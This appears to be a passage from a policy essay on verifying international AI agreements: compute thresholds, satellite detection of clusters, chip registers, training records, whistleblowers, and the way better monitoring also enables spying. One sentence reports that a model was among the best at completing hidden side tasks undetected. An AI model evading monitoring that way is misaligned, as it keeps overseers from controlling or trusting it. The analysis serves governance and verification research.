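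The example has limits, because neither product is a weapon. Anthropic separates vetted users from everyone else rather than armies from civilians, and it does even that loosely. Any customer on its enterprise plan can use a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1, and Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code. Anthropic also expects Fable's safeguards to block some harmless requests. If the developer can read the requests and still cannot sort them perfectly, an outside inspector with less information would probably do worse.

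AI is also highly integrated. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes it as a "system enabler" that can be added to almost any civilian or military technology. Ukraine, for example, has used image-recognition software to search drone footage for Russian troops. Experts disagree about how easily armies can adapt civilian AI, according to the article. Where adaptation takes months of work on military equipment, inspectors would have evidence to look for beyond the model's weights.

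### Why large training clusters are different

AI software fits the dead zone well, but the clusters of chips that train frontier models do not, because they are large, scarce and expensive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. It cites a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. The test is a single study, as the paper points out, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

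A compute threshold applies regardless of who ordered the run, so inspectors only have to tell large training runs from other computing. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this moves what the treaty controls out of the dead zone and closer to warships, which are easy to recognise but widely used. However, the treaty then no longer distinguishes civilian from military AI, so hospitals and companies lose access to the larger models, as armies do.

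How far visibility helps depends on where the limit is. Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as before. A site with 10,000 of them would need:

- about 3 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft;
- about 9½ months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP;
- almost 8 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could help greatly in enforcing that limit, because a site small enough to escape them would take too long to complete a prohibited training run for it to be useful. They would help much less in enforcing MIRI's lower cap. The limits that are easiest to verify are also the least restrictive, since a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow most or all of the training that MIRI wants to stop.

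One of those two proposals also limits a cluster's total speed to 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is roughly the maximum speed of 10,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, which happens to be near the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Drafters could deliberately base limits on what inspectors can detect. They would still have to lower the limits as training became more efficient, until clusters at the limit were too small to find reliably.

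### Better monitoring is also better spying

Even a visible computing cluster contains secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring could make an AI agreement harder to reach. He begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have provided reassurance because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Each government chose its number based on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

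Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a threshold. Neither would have to stop, but each would get a warning of what the other was building. He thinks such an agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since the side in the lead would prefer surprise if it expected one.

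To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and what they have been doing. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory trains its models. AI increases this risk because software that can find a hidden training run can also combine routine compliance data with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to infer a rival's plans. A government must also consider what future software might extract from data it hands over today.

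Daley expects these fears to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which makes the other side less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in that other country then use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. During the nuclear talks, the science limited the argument over cheating but could not settle it. Opponents of a test ban relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat trying to muffle an explosion, while supporters stressed how hard that would be.

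He supports this with history and reasoning but does not measure how strong the effect would be for AI. Governments have sometimes escaped the cycle. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors could therefore check whether a missile was banned without studying all of it.

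Daley wants AI monitoring to have a quality he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to separate the data that show compliance from a country's secrets, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore whatever else they saw would not be enough. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of sensitive information in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that anyone could do this across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Fujimoto and Benz say that there is no method comparable to nuclear verification for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen.

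If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after it has ended, the model already exists and somebody may have copied it. Daley therefore wants records that monitors can check during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. He also recommends that the two sides test the equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

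### Chip registers and inspections

A chip register would record where every advanced AI chip is and who owns it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global one, with a documented chain of custody from the factory and identity checks on buyers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such registers to the IAEA's accounting. It also compares monitoring electricity use to the environmental sampling that nuclear inspectors do, but cautions that both analogies have important limits.

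Registers should work best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-speed memory that frontier AI chips need, so officials could follow chips from a small number of factories. A register does not depend on a particular threshold, since it records every chip, however few its owner buys. But small thefts would become more serious if the threshold fell. A register would also reveal how much computing power a country has, which is sensitive, but much less sensitive than how the country uses it.

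Chips that companies have already sold are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, so the figure is not evidence of a secret cluster. But a million untracked chips is still a very large gap, because MIRI's draft lets an owner keep only sixteen H100s unmonitored.

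Once officials know where the chips are, inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. They reject voluntary reporting because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think physical access, cameras, and measurements of power and data traffic would be technically sufficient at known sites. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut.

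That conclusion covers only the technical side, because the study leaves out law, commercial interests and sovereignty. It also does not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that governments would object most strongly to these checks, because one data centre may serve a bank, a laboratory and an intelligence agency. Putting defence work in separate buildings would reduce the problem, but the treaty would then need another way to check those buildings.

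Detecting hidden sites is the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state hiding a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Inspectors would need the right to visit suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for such visits, but no party has ever requested one.

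### Training records

Inspectors could check records of what the chips did instead of watching the chips themselves. The developer would first declare the code, data and amount of compute for a run. The chips, or devices attached to them, would then produce records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A trusted computer could repeat small parts of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Inspectors would also compare the total recorded work with what the cluster could have done in that time, since a large difference might mean that the cluster had also run something else.

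*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical sources for such records. Security features inside the chips could give the most detail, but a government may not trust chips that a rival's companies designed or made. Network taps, which read the data passing between chips, could work with existing hardware. So could simpler sensors such as power meters, although analysing their readings raises unsolved problems.

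*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recording would provide raw evidence of how the cluster was used, but another method would still have to establish whether the declaration was correct and the work permitted.

Training records come closest to meeting Daley's requirements, because a computer could compare them with the declaration during the training run and show inspectors only whether they match. However, Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods of verification until researchers make substantial progress, although they found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. Their study covers the use of thousands of chips for months, so its methods would not reveal a small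 experiment.

A training record also doesn't show how people use the model afterwards. Monitoring that would mean analysing users' requests and the model's answers, which could expose business plans, medical questions and military work. Software could read these and report only suspected violations, but governments would have to trust the software, and it would still be hard to tell a security team from an intruder.

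### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues consider three further sources of evidence the most ready to use: interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Inspectors could question researchers separately about their work and look for contradictions. The chemical weapons treaty already lets inspectors interview staff. These methods can work without access to a model's weights, though a knowledgeable employee may reveal more confidential information than power monitoring would.

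Small computing clusters matter most for bans on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the new methods in two well-known language models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want more computing power. If they tried to use a monitored cluster, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar training method in the code. They would discover the research late, but perhaps before anyone had used it to build a much more capable model.

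Scher lists 28 measures. For declared laboratories, he suggests software that reviews code for forbidden methods and reports only possible violations. Full-time auditors could also work inside the most important organisations, as US regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Inspectors might look for unexplained improvements in models, but test results can mislead. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

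Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. He points to the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. Few insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, despite its size.

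Criminal penalties would also make experts harder to recruit. Scher guesses that such penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Penalties, like interviews, would matter less if AI agents did most of the research.

Checks on people can also do harm. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of his options are very intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Whistleblower channels carry less risk because they do not require watching everyone.

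### What each line would require

A purpose test needs the most context. Inspectors would have to know who uses a model and why, and in the Mythos example they could learn neither from the weights. They could ask a company for contracts and customer records, but a hostile user may look like any other customer until an attack. An informant inside a project might reveal its aim earlier.

Rules on military use have a similar problem. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards, even without considering AI in detail. To check that a drone cannot choose its own targets, inspectors would need to examine its software, and an update after the inspection could give it that ability. Logs might show whether a person approved a strike, but the army would control them. To check the promise about nuclear weapons that the American and Chinese presidents made in Lima, inspectors would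 need to see how each country commands its nuclear forces, which neither is likely to allow.

Compute limits offer the best chance of detecting a breach early, but only at sites inspectors can find. Checking compliance with research bans depends much more on people, and the information that would prove a breach is often what a laboratory most wants to protect.

| Dividing line | What an inspector would need to see | What that would reveal | How early a breach would show |
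|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | users, contracts, plans and some of the requests people send to the model | customers' secrets, intelligence targets and military plans | usually after hostile use, unless an insider reports it |
| Training compute | where the chips are, how much power they draw and what work they have done | a country's computing capacity and parts of a laboratory's training process | before or during training at a known site; possibly never at a small hidden one |
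| Field of research | code, experiment records, staff interviews and the work of AI agents | unpublished methods and researchers' private communications | often after the method works, when somebody uses it in a monitored run or reports it |
| Military use | weapon software, settings, logs and command procedures | how weapons perform and how an army would fight | mostly after use, if at all |
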